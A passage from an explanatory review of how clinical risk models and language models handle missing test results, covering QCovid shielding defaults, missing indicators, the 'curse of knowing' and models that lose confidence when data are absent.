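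The harm was limited because the advice was voluntary, England was already in lockdown, and many people still went out. In a late February survey of people on the earlier list, the Office for National Statistics found that 81% had left home in the previous week, although the advice allowed some trips.

Being missed could be much worse, because an overlooked person under 65 would wait longer for a vaccine during a winter of high infection and would not receive the support that came with the list. Clinically Vulnerable Families, which represents people at high risk from Covid-19, told the public inquiry that adults with learning disabilities were not added to the list until 19 February 2021, although evidence published the previous November had put their death rate from Covid-19 at 3.6 times that of the general population (CVF, 2024).

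It is not known whether shielding reduced deaths, according to an official summary of the programme up to August 2020, published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024). Harries explains that it was hard to work out how many people on the list would have died without shielding, because they were so varied and the virus was so new.

The two measures therefore need different thresholds. Suppose that vaccinating someone early without need counts as 1 unit of harm, six weeks of needless shielding as 10, and failing to prevent a death as 1,000. If either measure would prevent the death, the rule *C* / (*C* + *M*) gives a threshold of about 0.1% for early vaccination and 1% for shielding. With these weights, the man with a risk of 0.11% should get an early vaccine but no advice to stay at home. The same is true of someone at 0.5%, the threshold that officials used for both measures. The weights are invented,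 but whenever needless shielding is worse than a needless early vaccination, using a single list means either vaccinating too few people early or telling too many to stay at home.

Older people got even less of the benefit from the list, because the health service had already offered a vaccine to people over 70. Pulse's figures include 683,000 people of that age, about 45% of those added. If a default put one of them on the list, the main result was the shielding advice and the support that came with it. NHS England told people to keep shielding even after two doses, until researchers had formally assessed how well the vaccines worked.

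### How GPs could correct an entry

NHS Digital added people without asking GPs to approve each one, but a GP or hospital doctor could remove a patient at any time. According to Vision Health's *Population Risk Assessment (England)*, a guide to one of the record systems GPs use, a patient's record carried the comment "Calculated using assumed values" if NHS Digital had used a default. The software could list these patients separately for review. The GP could enter the patient's actual weight or ethnicity in an online version of QCovid and, if the new result was low enough, change the patient's risk category and let them know. GPs could also look up patients who had scored below the threshold, in case the central records had missed something.

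NHS England told doctors that patients taken off the list should still go ahead with vaccination if they had already been invited. A correction could therefore end the shielding advice without taking away the earlier vaccination.

Corrections depended heavily on patients asking for them. Hazell and colleagues told GPs they didn't need to use the online tool systematically, and NHS England's outline of the letter to patients doesn't mention defaults. Patients who did ask might not get a clear answer. General Practice Content Commons' *Explainer information for patients about QCOVID* (2021), written for surgeries' websites, said that the surgery could not repeat NHS Digital's analysis and so could not explain why a person was on the list. The online tool's result might differ because the central search had also used hospital records.

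Reviewing patients fell to surgeries already busy with vaccinations. Lucy Martin, a GP in Dudley, told Pulse that the reviews had taken many hours and still had not resolved every case. *Number of people added by QCOVID by week*, an unsigned analysis of the list, found that the number of people added by QCovid stayed fairly stable until the end of March. If that is right, GPs probably removed few of them while the shielding advice was in force.

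A GP could see from the comment in the record that the estimate relied on an assumption, but not how much the assumption mattered. *QCovid algorithm* (2022), the Department for Health and Social Care and NHS Digital's description of the online tool, gives a sample result with one figure for absolute risk and one for relative risk, and no range around either. The default also raised the estimate without showing the uncertainty that justified raising it. Running the model once with a BMI of 22 and once with 31 would have shown the GP how much the missing weight mattered. If the relative risk came out at 6 and 8, it would make little difference, but if it came out at 9 and 12, weighing the patient could decide whether they belonged on the list.

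GPs did get this kind of guidance for women who had had gestational diabetes, a form of diabetes that develops in pregnancy and often goes away after the birth. QCovid has no input for this condition, so the assessment could treat these women as if they had type 2 diabetes, and some healthy women received shielding letters. Hazell and colleagues include a flowchart for those with no other illness and a BMI between 16 and 41. A woman could come off the list if a blood-sugar test taken since the birth and within the past year was normal or only slightly raised. If she had no recent test, she stayed on the list while her GP arranged one, although many areas had paused routine blood tests because of the pandemic.

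## Models that learn from which tests were not ordered

NHS Digital chose the values it substituted for missing entries, and SOFA-2's designers chose to give an untested organ zero points. Developers can instead let a model learn from past patients what a missing result has usually meant. This depends on informative missingness, meaning that the absence of a value itself predicts the outcome. Missingness is often informative because clinicians test the patients who worry them. A doctor who doesn't order a lactate test may have noticed that the patient was chatting and had warm hands but recorded neither. The missing lactate is then the only sign in the data of what the doctor saw.

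### Adding absence to a risk equation

The simplest way to use absence is to add a missing indicator to a logistic regression, a standard equation for estimating the risk *p* of a yes-or-no outcome. The equation adds up weighted inputs to give the logarithm of the odds:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = β₀ + β₁ × lactate + β₂ × age + γ × missing

"Missing" is 1 if the patient has no lactate result and 0 otherwise, and training fits the weights to data from past patients. The equation still requires a lactate value, so the developer fills the gap with a fixed number, and γ corrects for it. A negative γ means that untested patients had a lower risk than tested patients of the same age whose result equalled the filled-in number, and a positive γ means a higher risk.

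The sign of γ therefore depends partly on the value the developer fills in. Suppose that, at a given age, 6% of patients with a lactate of 1 die, 10% of those with a lactate of 2, and 4% of those with no result. If the developer fills gaps with 1, γ is −0.43, because 4% is lower than 6%. If the developer fills them with 0, γ is +0.13, because 4% is higher than the 3.5% risk the equation gives at a lactate of 0, a level no patient has. The prediction for an untested patient is 4% either way.

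This model rates an untested patient as safer than a patient with a normal result, whereas SOFA-2 scores the two the same. A model that learns how to treat missing values can therefore rate untested patients as safer than one that assumes their results are normal. The 4% is correct for untested patients as a group, but too low for those the doctor misjudged.

In the review by Sisk and colleagues, 24 of 36 papers used either a missing indicator or a summary of the testing pattern, such as how many times staff repeated a test. Groenwold cites a study in which, for many common laboratory tests, the time of the request predicted death within three years better than the result did. The main practical drawback of missing indicators is that adding one per test can double the number of inputs.

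### Letting old results fade

An indicator records whether a result exists, but not whether it is six hours or six days old. In *Recurrent Neural Networks for Multivariate Time Series with Missing Values*, Che, Purushotham and colleagues (2018) designed a network called GRU-D that accounts for a result's age. A recurrent network reads a patient's record one time step at a time and keeps a running summary. At each step, GRU-D receives three inputs for every test: the value, a mask that is 1 if staff measured it at that step and 0 if they didn't, and the time since the last measurement.

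When there is no new result, GRU-D uses a mixture of the last result and the average in the training data:

decay = exp(−max(0, *w* × time + *b*))

value used = decay × last result + (1 − decay) × average

The decay is close to 1 just after a measurement and falls towards 0. Training sets *w* and *b* separately for each test, so a result that changes slowly can keep its influence for longer. For example, if a patient's last creatinine, a measure of kidney function, was 3.0 mg/dL and the average is 1.2, then with *w* at 0.1 per hour and *b* at 0, the network uses 2.1 after seven hours and about 1.4 after a day. The running summary fades in a similar way.

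Che and colleagues justify the fading by noting that the body tends to return to its usual state. This is less true of a patient whose kidneys have failed, and after a day without a new test, a very abnormal result can fade to an almost normal value. The network can compensate, because the mask marks the 1.4 as filled in rather than measured, and it may have learned in training that patients like this one are still at risk. Whether it does depends on the patients in the training data.

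In tests on intensive-care records, GRU-D outperformed versions of the same network that used simpler imputation. Like the regression, though, it can learn only what missing tests indicated about the patients it was trained on.

### What the data teach about untested patients

In intensive care, patients with more missing tests tend to be less ill. *A New Insight Into Missing Data in Intensive Care Unit Patient Profiles* (Sharafoddini, Dubin and colleagues, 2019) covers 36 blood tests in 32,618 patients in Boston. The share of tests missing on the first day correlated at −0.32 with SAPS-II, a score for severity of illness. SAPS-II uses several of the same tests, which may explain part of the link, but patients with more missing tests also tended to have fewer long-term illnesses (a correlation of −0.23).

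The team then tried to predict death within 30 days using only indicators of which tests each patient was missing. Averaged over their models, this gave an AUROC of 0.60, compared with 0.64 for SAPS-II alone and 0.73 for the two together. The indicators became more prominent by the third day. Sharafoddini and colleagues suggest that most patients get the same tests on arrival, and that doctors become more selective once they know how a patient is doing. They also warn that clinicians order different tests for similar symptoms, so a model with indicators learns from "practice patterns rather than physiologic patterns".

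A missing test can raise or lower a patient's estimated risk, depending on the test and the outcome. Kobayashi, Jeanselme and Joshi (2025), in *Mind the data gap*, fitted a logistic regression to 5,000 hospital patients from the Boston database MIMIC-IV. For death in hospital, the two largest weights were for a missing red-cell count (−2.44) and missing bicarbonate (−1.93), both of which lowered the estimated risk. A missing oxygen saturation raised it (+1.05), similar to the pattern in the Bordeaux trauma patients, whose missing oxygen entries were a sign of severe injury. Missing bicarbonate lowered the estimated risk of death but raised the estimated chance of a long stay.

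These weights are hard to interpret one at a time. Missing haematocrit had a weight of +0.94 and a missing white-cell count +0.61, but both results come from the same blood count as the red-cell count, so a patient who lacks one usually lacks all three. The three weights add up to −0.89, a much weaker effect than the −2.44 for a missing red-cell count alone. A developer who wants to know whether a model treats missing tests as a sign of lower risk should therefore remove the results of a whole group of tests at once and see how the prediction changes.

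Indicators don't always help. Ehrig, Bullock and colleagues (2025), in *Imputation and Missing Indicators for Handling Missing Longitudinal Data*, simulated 250 older patients with five yearly visits each and predicted whether they had fallen since their previous visit. When 20% or 50% of the values for four inputs were missing, the AUROC was about the same with and without indicators, even when the simulated falls depended on which values were missing. This may be because the model also used each patient's tendency to fall across all five visits, which left little for the indicators to add.

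### Filling the gaps or leaving them empty

A model can also use the fact that a value is missing without being given an explicit indicator, which makes comparisons of imputation methods harder to interpret. In a 2025 study of children on ventilators, Digitale and colleagues compared six ways of handling missing values. The records covered 1,220 periods on a ventilator, divided into four-hour blocks with 99 variables. The original data had 18.2% of values missing, and the artificial copies had about 10%, 18% or 36% missing. One model predicted whether the child would be successfully off the ventilator 12 hours later, and another predicted blood pressure four hours ahead.

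Five of the methods filled the gaps with the average, the last recorded value, or one of three kinds of statistical estimate. The sixth left the gaps empty and used gradient-boosted trees, which sort patients by a series of yes-or-no splits and can send those with no value down whichever branch gives better predictions. Carrying the last value forward filled the gaps most accurately, but it improved prediction by an average of only 1.28% over the other methods.

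Filling gaps with the average gave the least accurate values, but the trees still predicted the end of ventilation almost as well with it as with the best method. Digitale and colleagues suggest that machine learning can exploit the pattern a constant value creates, as it can when developers fill every gap with zero. The average did worse in a linear model, which can't single out one value.

The team left out explicit indicators of missing data because a change in hospital practice can make them misleading. They also advise developers who leave gaps empty to monitor missing-data patterns, since the trees may be relying on them. Their comparison can't show how informative a doctor's decision not to test is, because they filled the real gaps and made new ones by formula. Carrying the last value forward may have benefited from how they filled the original gaps, though it still did well on values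 that had never been missing.

### The curse of knowing

Groenwold calls what can happen after such a model enters a clinic "the curse of knowing". In the example of family doctors and cholesterol, a missing measurement is a sign of low risk only until the doctors learn that ordering the test affects the score. Some may then test everyone to complete the record, and others may avoid testing patients they think are well because a test would raise their scores. Either change makes the score wrong. If developers retrain the model on the new records, it learns the doctors' new habits, which can change again.

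Groenwold's artificial patients show how large the errors can be. Each has two numbers between 0 and 1. One is a measurement that the doctor may or may not take, and the other is never in the record, so it can stand for what the doctor sees but doesn't write down. Higher values of either number raise the patient's risk and make the doctor more likely to take the measurement:

| Both numbers | Risk of the outcome | Chance that the measurement is missing |
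|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7% | 95% |
| 0.5 | 27% | 50% |
| 1 | 95% | 0.7% |

Groenwold trained one model with a missing indicator and another with imputed values, and applied both to 20,000 new patients under four testing habits. The errors below are the average predicted risk minus the true risk, in percentage points.

| Who has the measurement | Indicator: AUROC | Indicator: error | Imputation: AUROC | Imputation: error |
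|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same habits as in training | 0.699 | −0.4 | 0.622 | −0.5 |
| Everyone | 0.663 | +10.4 | 0.663 | −4.2 |
| A random half | 0.541 | −2.4 | 0.663 | −4.3 |
| Nobody | 0.500 | −15.1 | Not possible | Not possible |

As long as doctors' measuring habits stay the same, the indicator model does better than a model trained and tested with the measurement available for every patient, which has an AUROC of 0.663. The doctor's decision to measure is more informative than the measurement alone because it reflects both numbers, including the one that isn't in the record.

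The errors are easiest to miss when a random half of patients have the measurement. The average error is only −2.4 points because two large errors nearly cancel out. The model overestimates risk by about 10 points for patients with a measurement, as it does when everyone has one, and underestimates it by about 15 points for patients without one, as it does when nobody has one. A hospital that checked only whether the total number of predicted cases matched the actual number would probably not notice either error.

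The simulation compares fixed habits and doesn't model how doctors would respond to a score, so it can't show how fast the problem would develop or whether it would be this severe. Groenwold expects less trouble when software flags patients automatically than when staff fill in a score chart by hand, because staff may not know which inputs the software uses. But staff who don't know the inputs will also find it harder to notice when a low score depends on a test the laboratory lost.

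A model that relies on testing decisions can also look accurate while giving clinicians little new information. Ehrig and colleagues mention the concern that such a model may only repeat a suspicion the clinician already had, for example in early detection of sepsis. If a doctor orders a lactate test because they suspect sepsis, and the model raises its sepsis estimate in response, the prediction is correct but doesn't alert anyone to a new risk.

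In *Imputation Free Deep Survival Prediction with Conditional Variational Autoencoders*, Hong, Acharya and colleagues (2026) found a smaller effect in a simulation with more inputs. They simulated patients with 15 risk factors that could be missing and compared predicted with true risks over time. When the pattern of missing data was the same in training and testing, a network given indicators of which values were missing had an error of 0.158, compared with 0.167 for one that filled gaps by regression. When the pattern differed, the error rose to 0.171 with indicators but barely changed with regression, at 0.166. The error of the team's own method, which learns a compressed description of each patient's missing values, rose from 0.158 to 0.163.

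Results on real records were less worrying. Hong and colleagues trained models on general-practice patients in London and tested them in North East England. For chronic kidney disease, models using indicators ranked patients as well as models using regression imputation. For death from any cause, the models using indicators were very slightly better (0.706 against 0.702 on a measure similar to AUROC). However, testing habits may not differ much between two regions of the same health service, and none of these doctors had changed their habits in response to the model.

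### Differences between building a model and using it

When a model moves into a clinic, testing habits can change, and the way software fills gaps in the data often changes too. A well-known example is QRISK3, which estimates the risk of heart disease and stroke in Britain. According to Hong and colleagues, its developers used multiple imputation that took into account whether each patient later fell ill, but the version in use fills gaps with an average for the patient's age and sex. Clinics can't use the original method because they don't know who will fall ill.

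Tsvetanova and colleagues tested the effect of such mismatches in a 2025 simulation with 600 scenarios. Each scenario used 100,000 patients to build a model and another 100,000 to test it. The model had two inputs, one of which was missing for 10%, 20% or 50% of patients. In some scenarios the values were missing purely by chance, and in others the probability that a value was missing depended on the other input, the missing value itself or the outcome.

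The team then compared five ways of handling missing inputs when using the finished model: require every input, fill gaps with the average, estimate them by regression, draw several plausible values, or switch to a separate model built without the missing input. For each, they asked which method of building the model gave the best predictions and which method of testing it accurately estimated how well it would perform.

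If the clinic will require every input, developers should generally use multiple imputation that includes the outcome. If the clinic will allow gaps, the results support using the clinic's own method of handling them throughout. When clinics fill gaps with the average, models built any other way were less well calibrated, whatever the reason for the missing values.

Filling in missing values with the average is a crude method that obscures the link between an input and the outcome. But a model trained on data filled in this way learns how much weight to give an input that is sometimes just an average. If it were trained on better data, it would learn the true strength of the link and then give filled-in values too much weight.

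If developers test a model with sophisticated imputation but the clinic fills in averages, the published accuracy does not measure how well the model works in practice. When missingness depended on both the missing value and the outcome, and the clinic was going to require every input, every method gave worse predictions and misleading test results. Clinicians could easily produce such data by ordering tests according to how ill patients look.

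The simulation used a simple regression with two inputs, and handling missing values the same way in training and in the clinic does not protect a model if testing habits change. The results still suggest that developers of any model that learns from missing data should know how the clinic's software will handle an empty field before they train the model.

### Telling a language model what absence means

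A hospital can try to explain missing tests to a language model in words. Kobayashi and colleagues at Columbia University ran two rounds of experiments on this. In the first, ten language models read blood results as a plain list and estimated the chance of death in hospital, a stay of more than seven days, or readmission within 30 days. The patients were 5,000 people from MIMIC-IV and a sample from Columbia's hospital, whose records the models could not have seen in training.

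The team either left missing tests off the list or wrote that staff had not measured them. They also tried telling the models to consider why values might be missing. The effects were inconsistent. Together, the two changes altered Qwen3 14B's mortality predictions by more than 16% and raised its calibration error by over half. GPT-OSS 20B became better calibrated when predicting long stays but worse calibrated when predicting deaths.

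One reply from GPT-OSS 20B concerned a 42-year-old patient with no result for lactate, blood gases or INR, a clotting test. The model inferred from these gaps that doctors had not suspected severe sepsis, and that the patient was probably breathing normally without extra oxygen and was not taking an anticoagulant. These inferences are reasonable if somebody considered the tests and decided against them, but not if the blood sample is still on its way to the laboratory.

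*Aligning Probabilistic Beliefs under Informative Missingness* describes the team's second round, which used 500 coronary-care patients from MIMIC-IV. The models used data from the first 48 hours to estimate the risk of death in the unit. One prompt asked them to analyse why values were missing and whether this might be informative. Another told them that "missing values reflect a clinician's decision that the patient is stable" and that they should count absence as a protective sign.

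The table gives calibration error in percentage points. Calibration error is the average gap, across groups of patients with similar predictions, between the predicted risk and the share of patients who died. The number after each model's name is its size in billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model. MedGemma is a version of Gemma with extra medical training.

| Model | Missing tests left out | Listed as not measured | Asked why they are missing | Told that absence means stable |
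|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 54.4 | 53.9 | 47.0 | 44.6 |
| Qwen3 8B | 31.8 | 32.8 | 31.6 | 24.5 |
| Qwen3 14B | 26.0 | 26.0 | 28.3 | 17.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 29.7 | 28.5 | 33.6 | 22.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 33.2 | 31.7 | 41.7 | 23.7 |
| MedGemma 27B | 33.8 | 34.0 | 40.9 | 31.0 |

Listing the missing tests made little difference, so the models did not make much use of that information on their own. Asking the models why the tests were missing helped the smallest one and hurt the four largest. According to Kobayashi and colleagues, the larger models tended to raise their risk estimates when asked this, regardless of how many tests were missing. They treated missing tests as a warning, although in this unit they were generally a good sign. In the first round, larger models had seemed to gain more from such prompts, but the pattern was not statistically significant, and these results suggest the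 opposite.

Telling the models that absence meant stability helped all six. Gemma's log loss, which penalizes confident wrong predictions most, fell from 0.640 to 0.516. That was about the same as the 0.518 for a logistic regression with missing indicators that the team trained on the unit's own patients. One sentence had apparently given Gemma much of what the regression had to learn from data, although the regression was itself poorly calibrated, with an error of 27.6 points. Asking Gemma only why tests were missing raised its log loss to 0.788, which is worse than the 0.693 it would have scored by giving every patient a 50% risk.

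Part of this gain may have come from the instruction lowering the risk estimates for all patients, regardless of which tests were missing. The smallest model's error of 54 points almost certainly means that it greatly overestimated the risk, and the others probably did too, so lowering every estimate would have improved calibration. The team found that the instruction tended to help the same patients as the indicators in the regression, which suggests that it did more than this. But none of the four prompts simply told the models to lower their risk estimates, which would have helped to separate the two effects.

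Even the best result, 17.7 points, is too inaccurate for deciding who needs treatment. The models were also small by 2026 standards, so stronger ones may respond differently. Each model gave a single percentage with no range, so a clinician could not tell a firm estimate from one that depended heavily on missing tests.

Kobayashi and colleagues also showed the models 20 or 50 example patients from the same unit, with their outcomes. With 50 examples and the instruction about stability, the smallest model's calibration error fell from 44.6 to 14.5 points, the best result of all, while the 14B model's rose from 17.7 to 23.9. The examples could also make the larger models falsely reassuring, because they became overconfident about patients they had wrongly rated as low risk.

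### When the instruction is false

The sentence about stability reasonably summarized coronary care in one Boston hospital, but it is not true of every missing test. For example, in one reply that the team published, the model described an older patient with poor kidney function, mildly low blood pressure and mild breathing problems, then suggested that a missing oxygen saturation might reflect stability and so be protective. But in the team's own regression on a broader group of MIMIC-IV patients, a missing oxygen saturation was associated with a higher risk of death.

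Kobayashi and colleagues discuss false instructions only in theory. They argue that an instruction narrows the range of predictions a model might make. A true instruction reduces the number of examples the model needs to find a good prediction within that range, but a false one may exclude the best prediction, and more examples might not correct the error.

In the hypothetical blood test example, untested patients have an average risk of 3.4% when staff skip the test mainly in patients who look well, and the instruction is correct. If the analyser breaks down and nobody gets the test, the average risk is 7.6%, but a model that follows the instruction would still estimate about 3.4%. With an action threshold of 5%, the clinic would send all these patients home, including the 76 in every 1,000 who have the disease. The model's explanation might also describe the missing test as a good sign,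 which could make a doctor less likely to question the estimate.

Researchers could measure this danger by deleting results at random from existing records, so that the missing results are unrelated to the patient's condition, and checking how far the instruction lowers the estimated risk. Deleting only abnormal results would be a harder test, because any fall in the estimate would then be falsely reassuring.

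A hospital could also give the model a reason for each missing test, such as "not ordered", "result pending" or "sample lost", instead of the general instruction. Its ordering and laboratory systems should hold much of this information. The model could then treat a missing result as reassuring when a doctor decided not to test, but not when an analyser broke. When patients type their own results into a chatbot, there may be no such record. Kobayashi and colleagues point out that someone might enter only part of a blood test they don't understand, in which case the missing values reflect what the patient chose to type, not a clinician's judgement.

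## Models built to lose confidence when a test or scan is absent

A model that learns from missing tests can raise or lower a patient's estimated risk, but it still returns a single figure. Several research groups have built models designed to also report lower confidence when data are missing, so that clinicians can see when an estimate rests on too little information. These models could have three benefits: predictions stay accurate when data are missing, confidence falls when it should, and fewer sick patients are rated as healthy. The papers mostly test the first two. Each benefit needs its own evidence, because a model can rank patients almost as well without a scan and still greatly overstate its confidence in each prediction, and a model that expresses appropriate uncertainty can still rate a sick patient as probably healthy.

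### An Alzheimer's model that skips what is missing

Most people with memory problems can have an MRI scan, but measuring the proteins behind Alzheimer's disease takes a sample of spinal fluid or an expensive PET scan. *Imputation-free transformer learning enables robust Alzheimer's disease prediction and calibrated uncertainty quantification* (Schneuwly Diaz, Baghirova and colleagues, 2026) presents NITROGEN, a model for this situation. Its inputs are the thickness of many regions of the cortex, the patient's age, sex and years of education, a genetic test for the risk variant APOE ε4, and three proteins in spinal fluid. Its main task is to distinguish people with Alzheimer's from people with normal cognition.

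NITROGEN is a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. It turns each input into a list of numbers, then updates each list with a weighted average of the lists for all the inputs. The weights come from scores:

weight of an input = exp(its score) / sum of exp(score) over all inputs

When an input is missing, NITROGEN sets that input's score to minus infinity, which makes its weight exactly zero while the other weights still add up to 1. A second mask blanks out the missing input's own list, so no invented value enters the calculation. Another layer compares patients processed in the same batch, so a patient's result may depend slightly on which other patients are in it.

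The team trained NITROGEN on a research cohort called ADNI and applied it to two others without retraining. The table gives averages over ten training runs.

| Cohort | People | Missing data | NITROGEN's AUROC | Best AUROC of six models | Alzheimer's scans NITROGEN recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADNI (held-out scans) | 1,776 in the full cohort | Spinal fluid for 70% of scans | 0.924 | 0.935 | 83% |
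| AIBL | 684 | Spinal fluid and education for everyone | 0.901 | 0.918 | 70% |
| OASIS-3 | 1,078 | Spinal fluid for everyone | 0.710 | 0.719 | 75% |

NITROGEN remained accurate in AIBL, although no participant there had a spinal-fluid result. OASIS-3 also lacked these results, so its much lower AUROC probably has more to do with its mostly healthy participants. But most ADNI scans had no spinal-fluid result either, so NITROGEN had already learned to make predictions without one. The comparison is therefore a weak test of how the model performs without data it relies on.

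AUROC also poorly predicted how many patients a model would miss. In AIBL, the tree-based model XGBoost had the highest AUROC but missed about 60 of 155 Alzheimer's scans, while NITROGEN missed about 47.

In a harsher test, Schneuwly Diaz and colleagues hid everything except the thickness of one small part of the temporal lobe. Most models still ranked ADNI patients fairly well, with AUROCs of about 0.76, but their yes-or-no answers became useless. NITROGEN labelled every patient as having Alzheimer's. LightGBM, another tree-based model, labelled everyone as normal, though nobody had set that as its default. MA-Lasso, a simpler model, gave probabilities close to 50%, which reflected how little information it had.

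### Lowering confidence after the prediction

Skipping a missing input doesn't guarantee that a model becomes less sure. Schneuwly Diaz and colleagues therefore adjust NITROGEN's confidence in a separate step after training. They measure how much the model relies on each input by shuffling its values among patients and recording how far the predictions change for better or worse. They average these changes over all inputs of one kind, such as all the MRI measurements, and scale the averages so that the importance of all kinds of data adds up to 1. For each patient they then calculate

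adjusted uncertainty = *H* × (1 + β × total importance of the missing kinds)

*H* is the entropy of the prediction, −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*), where *p* is the estimated probability of Alzheimer's. It is 0 when *p* is 0% or 100%, and 1 when *p* is 50%. If the adjusted uncertainty is above 0.9, the software withholds its prediction, but the estimated probability doesn't change.

The network never learns this adjustment. The team tried values of β from 0 to 2 and chose 0.4, which best separated right from wrong predictions on 882 ADNI scans. They then reported results on the same scans, and the approximate numbers of errors can be calculated from those results.

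| Rule for withholding | Predictions given | Wrong predictions among them |
|---|---|---|
| Never withhold | 882 | 122 |
| Entropy alone above 0.9 | 774 | 83 |
| Adjusted uncertainty above 0.9 | 756 | 76 |

Most of the improvement came from entropy alone. The adjustment withheld 18 more predictions, about 7 wrong and 11 right. Even this gain may be overstated, since the team chose β to suit these scans. A statistical test showed that the whole procedure beat withholding predictions at random, but it did not show that the adjustment improved on using entropy alone.

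The effect was small partly because the adjustment raised average uncertainty only from 0.428 to 0.446. If 70% of these scans had no accompanying spinal fluid data, as in the full cohort, the missing data multiplied a patient's uncertainty by about 1.06. The software would then withhold probabilities between 28% and 72% for those patients, instead of between 32% and 68%.

The formula also can't catch the error when a model is confident but wrong that a patient is at low risk. With β at 0.4, it multiplies uncertainty by at most 1.4, even if every kind of data is missing. A predicted probability of 10% has an entropy of 0.47, so its adjusted uncertainty can't exceed 0.66, and the software still gives the answer.

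Without withholding, NITROGEN missed 69 of the 358 Alzheimer's scans in this set. Withholding can't increase that number, because it only removes answers, but the reported scores imply that it also removed about 37 correct Alzheimer's predictions. The rule for choosing β counted a missed patient and a false alarm as equally bad, so the team didn't tune the adjustment specifically to reduce missed patients.

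The importance measure also has weaknesses. Because it averages over inputs of the same kind, a scan with 100 measurements that each matter a little can rank below a single genetic result, even if losing the whole scan would do far more damage. The measure is also the same for every patient, so a missing test raises uncertainty by the same proportion whether a patient's other results agree or conflict. Schneuwly Diaz and colleagues add that NITROGEN's probabilities may already reflect some of the missing information, in which case the adjustment counts it twice.

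Developers can instead make uncertainty part of training, as Nguyen, Doan and colleagues (2025) do in *Are You SURE?* Their system reconstructs a missing input, estimates how wrong the reconstruction might be, and calculates how much that error would change the output. Suppose a reconstructed blood test has a standard deviation of 2 units. If each unit moves a patient's risk score by 3 points, the missing test adds a standard deviation of 6 points to the score. The test's absence adds almost no uncertainty for a patient whose score hardly depends on it.

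The training rewards a high correlation between estimated uncertainty and actual error. This helps rank predictions by reliability but doesn't determine the scale of the uncertainty estimates, since halving them all would leave the correlation unchanged. Nguyen and colleagues tested the system on tasks such as judging sentiment and classifying books by genre, not on patients.

### Patients as probability distributions

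Zhou, Zhang and Li (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Foundation Models for Clinical Data*, represent a patient's underlying condition as a probability distribution, which should be wider when the record leaves more doubt about that condition. Their model is a foundation model, meaning a large model that developers train on broad data and then adapt to particular tasks. To predict an outcome, it draws several possible conditions from the distribution, makes a prediction for each and averages the predictions.

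Such a model can combine several sources by giving each its own distribution and multiplying the distributions, a method called a product of experts. *Multimodal Generative Models for Scalable Weakly-Supervised Learning* (2018) used this method to handle missing sources. *Multimodal Variational Autoencoders for Semi-Supervised Learning* (2021) describes how a missing source contributes a factor of 1, which leaves the product unchanged.

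The precision of a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution is 1 divided by its variance. When Gaussians are multiplied, their precisions add, and the new mean is the average of their means, weighted by precision. Suppose a disease's severity lies on a single scale, and anyone above 1.5 has the disease. Before any tests, the model uses the distribution for all patients, which has a mean of 0 and a precision of 1. For one patient, a memory test points to a severity of 2 with a precision of 3, and a scan points to 2.4 with a precision of 5.

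| Sources available | Precision | Mean | Standard deviation | Probability of disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory test and scan | 1 + 3 + 5 = 9 | 2.0 | 0.33 | 93% |
| Memory test only | 1 + 3 = 4 | 1.5 | 0.50 | 50% |
| Neither | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 7% |

Removing a source always widens the distribution but doesn't necessarily raise the estimated risk. With neither test, the distribution is at its widest, yet the probability of disease is only 7%, the rate among all patients. That 7% has an entropy of 0.35, so a rule based on entropy, like NITROGEN's, would treat it as a fairly confident answer even though the model has no information on the patient. To avoid this, the software would have to check the width of the distribution as well as the final percentage.

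Zhou and colleagues use the product only to combine records from different points in a patient's history. Within one record, an attention layer pools the available sources, and small networks estimate the mean and variance from the result. When a source is missing, the distribution widens only if the networks have learned to widen it. The product also assumes that each record gives independent evidence about the patient's condition. If hospital software copied the same scan into two records, the precision in the example would rise from 9 to 14 without any new information.

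The team tested the model on patient data from the MIMIC database and hid a growing share of the sources. The table gives the AUROC for each share hidden.

| Model | 0% missing | 25% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient as a distribution | 0.861 | 0.842 | 0.816 | 0.772 |
| Patient as a single point | 0.846 | 0.823 | 0.791 | 0.743 |
| Best of three standard models | 0.835 | 0.802 | 0.768 | 0.712 |

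Accuracy fell by 0.089 with the distribution, 0.103 with a single point and 0.123 with the best standard model. Because the single-point version also lost less accuracy than the standard models, the distribution explains only part of the improvement over them.

The distribution also reduced calibration error from 6.8 to 4.1 percentage points. Zhou and colleagues report this error only for all patients together, not for each level of missing data, so it is unclear whether confidence fell by the right amount when more sources were missing. They also don't report how many sick patients the model rated as low risk.

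### What hiding inputs at random teaches

Zhou and colleagues hide random sources or time periods in each patient's record during training to prepare the model for incomplete records. The model learns to reconstruct the hidden data and to produce similar distributions from different partial copies of the same record. Without the similarity requirement, AUROC fell from 0.861 to 0.842 and calibration error rose to 6.7 points.

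Because of that requirement, the training penalises any difference between the copies' distributions, including a difference in width, even though a copy with more data missing should produce a wider distribution. This discourages some of the loss of confidence that the model is supposed to show, and the rest of the training has to make up for it.

Hiding data at random also trains a model to treat missing data as uninformative about the patient. In the hypothetical blood test example, the model would learn to give every untested patient the averaged risk of 7.6%, which is right only if patients go untested at random.

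That figure is dangerously low when patients miss a test because they are too ill to have it. If half of the untested patients would have a high result (a 30% risk) and half a normal one (2%), their average risk is 16%, but the model still estimates 7.6%. *Embracing Aleatoric Uncertainty in Medical Multimodal Learning with Missing Modalities* (Gong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from ADNI, where patients with advanced dementia are missing brain scans. A model trained by hiding scans at random would not learn that a missing scan can be a sign of advanced dementia.

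Gong and colleagues represent each data source as a Gaussian distribution, assign high uncertainty to missing sources, and give more weight to sources with less uncertainty. Adding this method to an existing model raised its AUROC for predicting death in MIMIC-IV from 0.900 to 0.923. The team then removed between 10% and 70% of the data. The AUROC stayed around 0.85 with up to 50% of the data missing completely at random, but only up to 30% when data were missing not at random. These tests measured how well the model ranked patients. They did not measure whether its uncertainty rose to match its errors or how many sick patients it missed.

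Hiding inputs at random during training is still useful when real gaps come from equipment failures, and it may make a model less dependent on one hospital's testing habits. If developers know that the sickest patients often miss a scan, they could hide scans more often for those patients.

### Sets of answers with a chosen coverage

Conformal prediction returns a set of possible answers instead of one, and uses the model's past errors to decide how large the set is. The set should include the right answer for a chosen share of patients, such as 90%, which is called the coverage.

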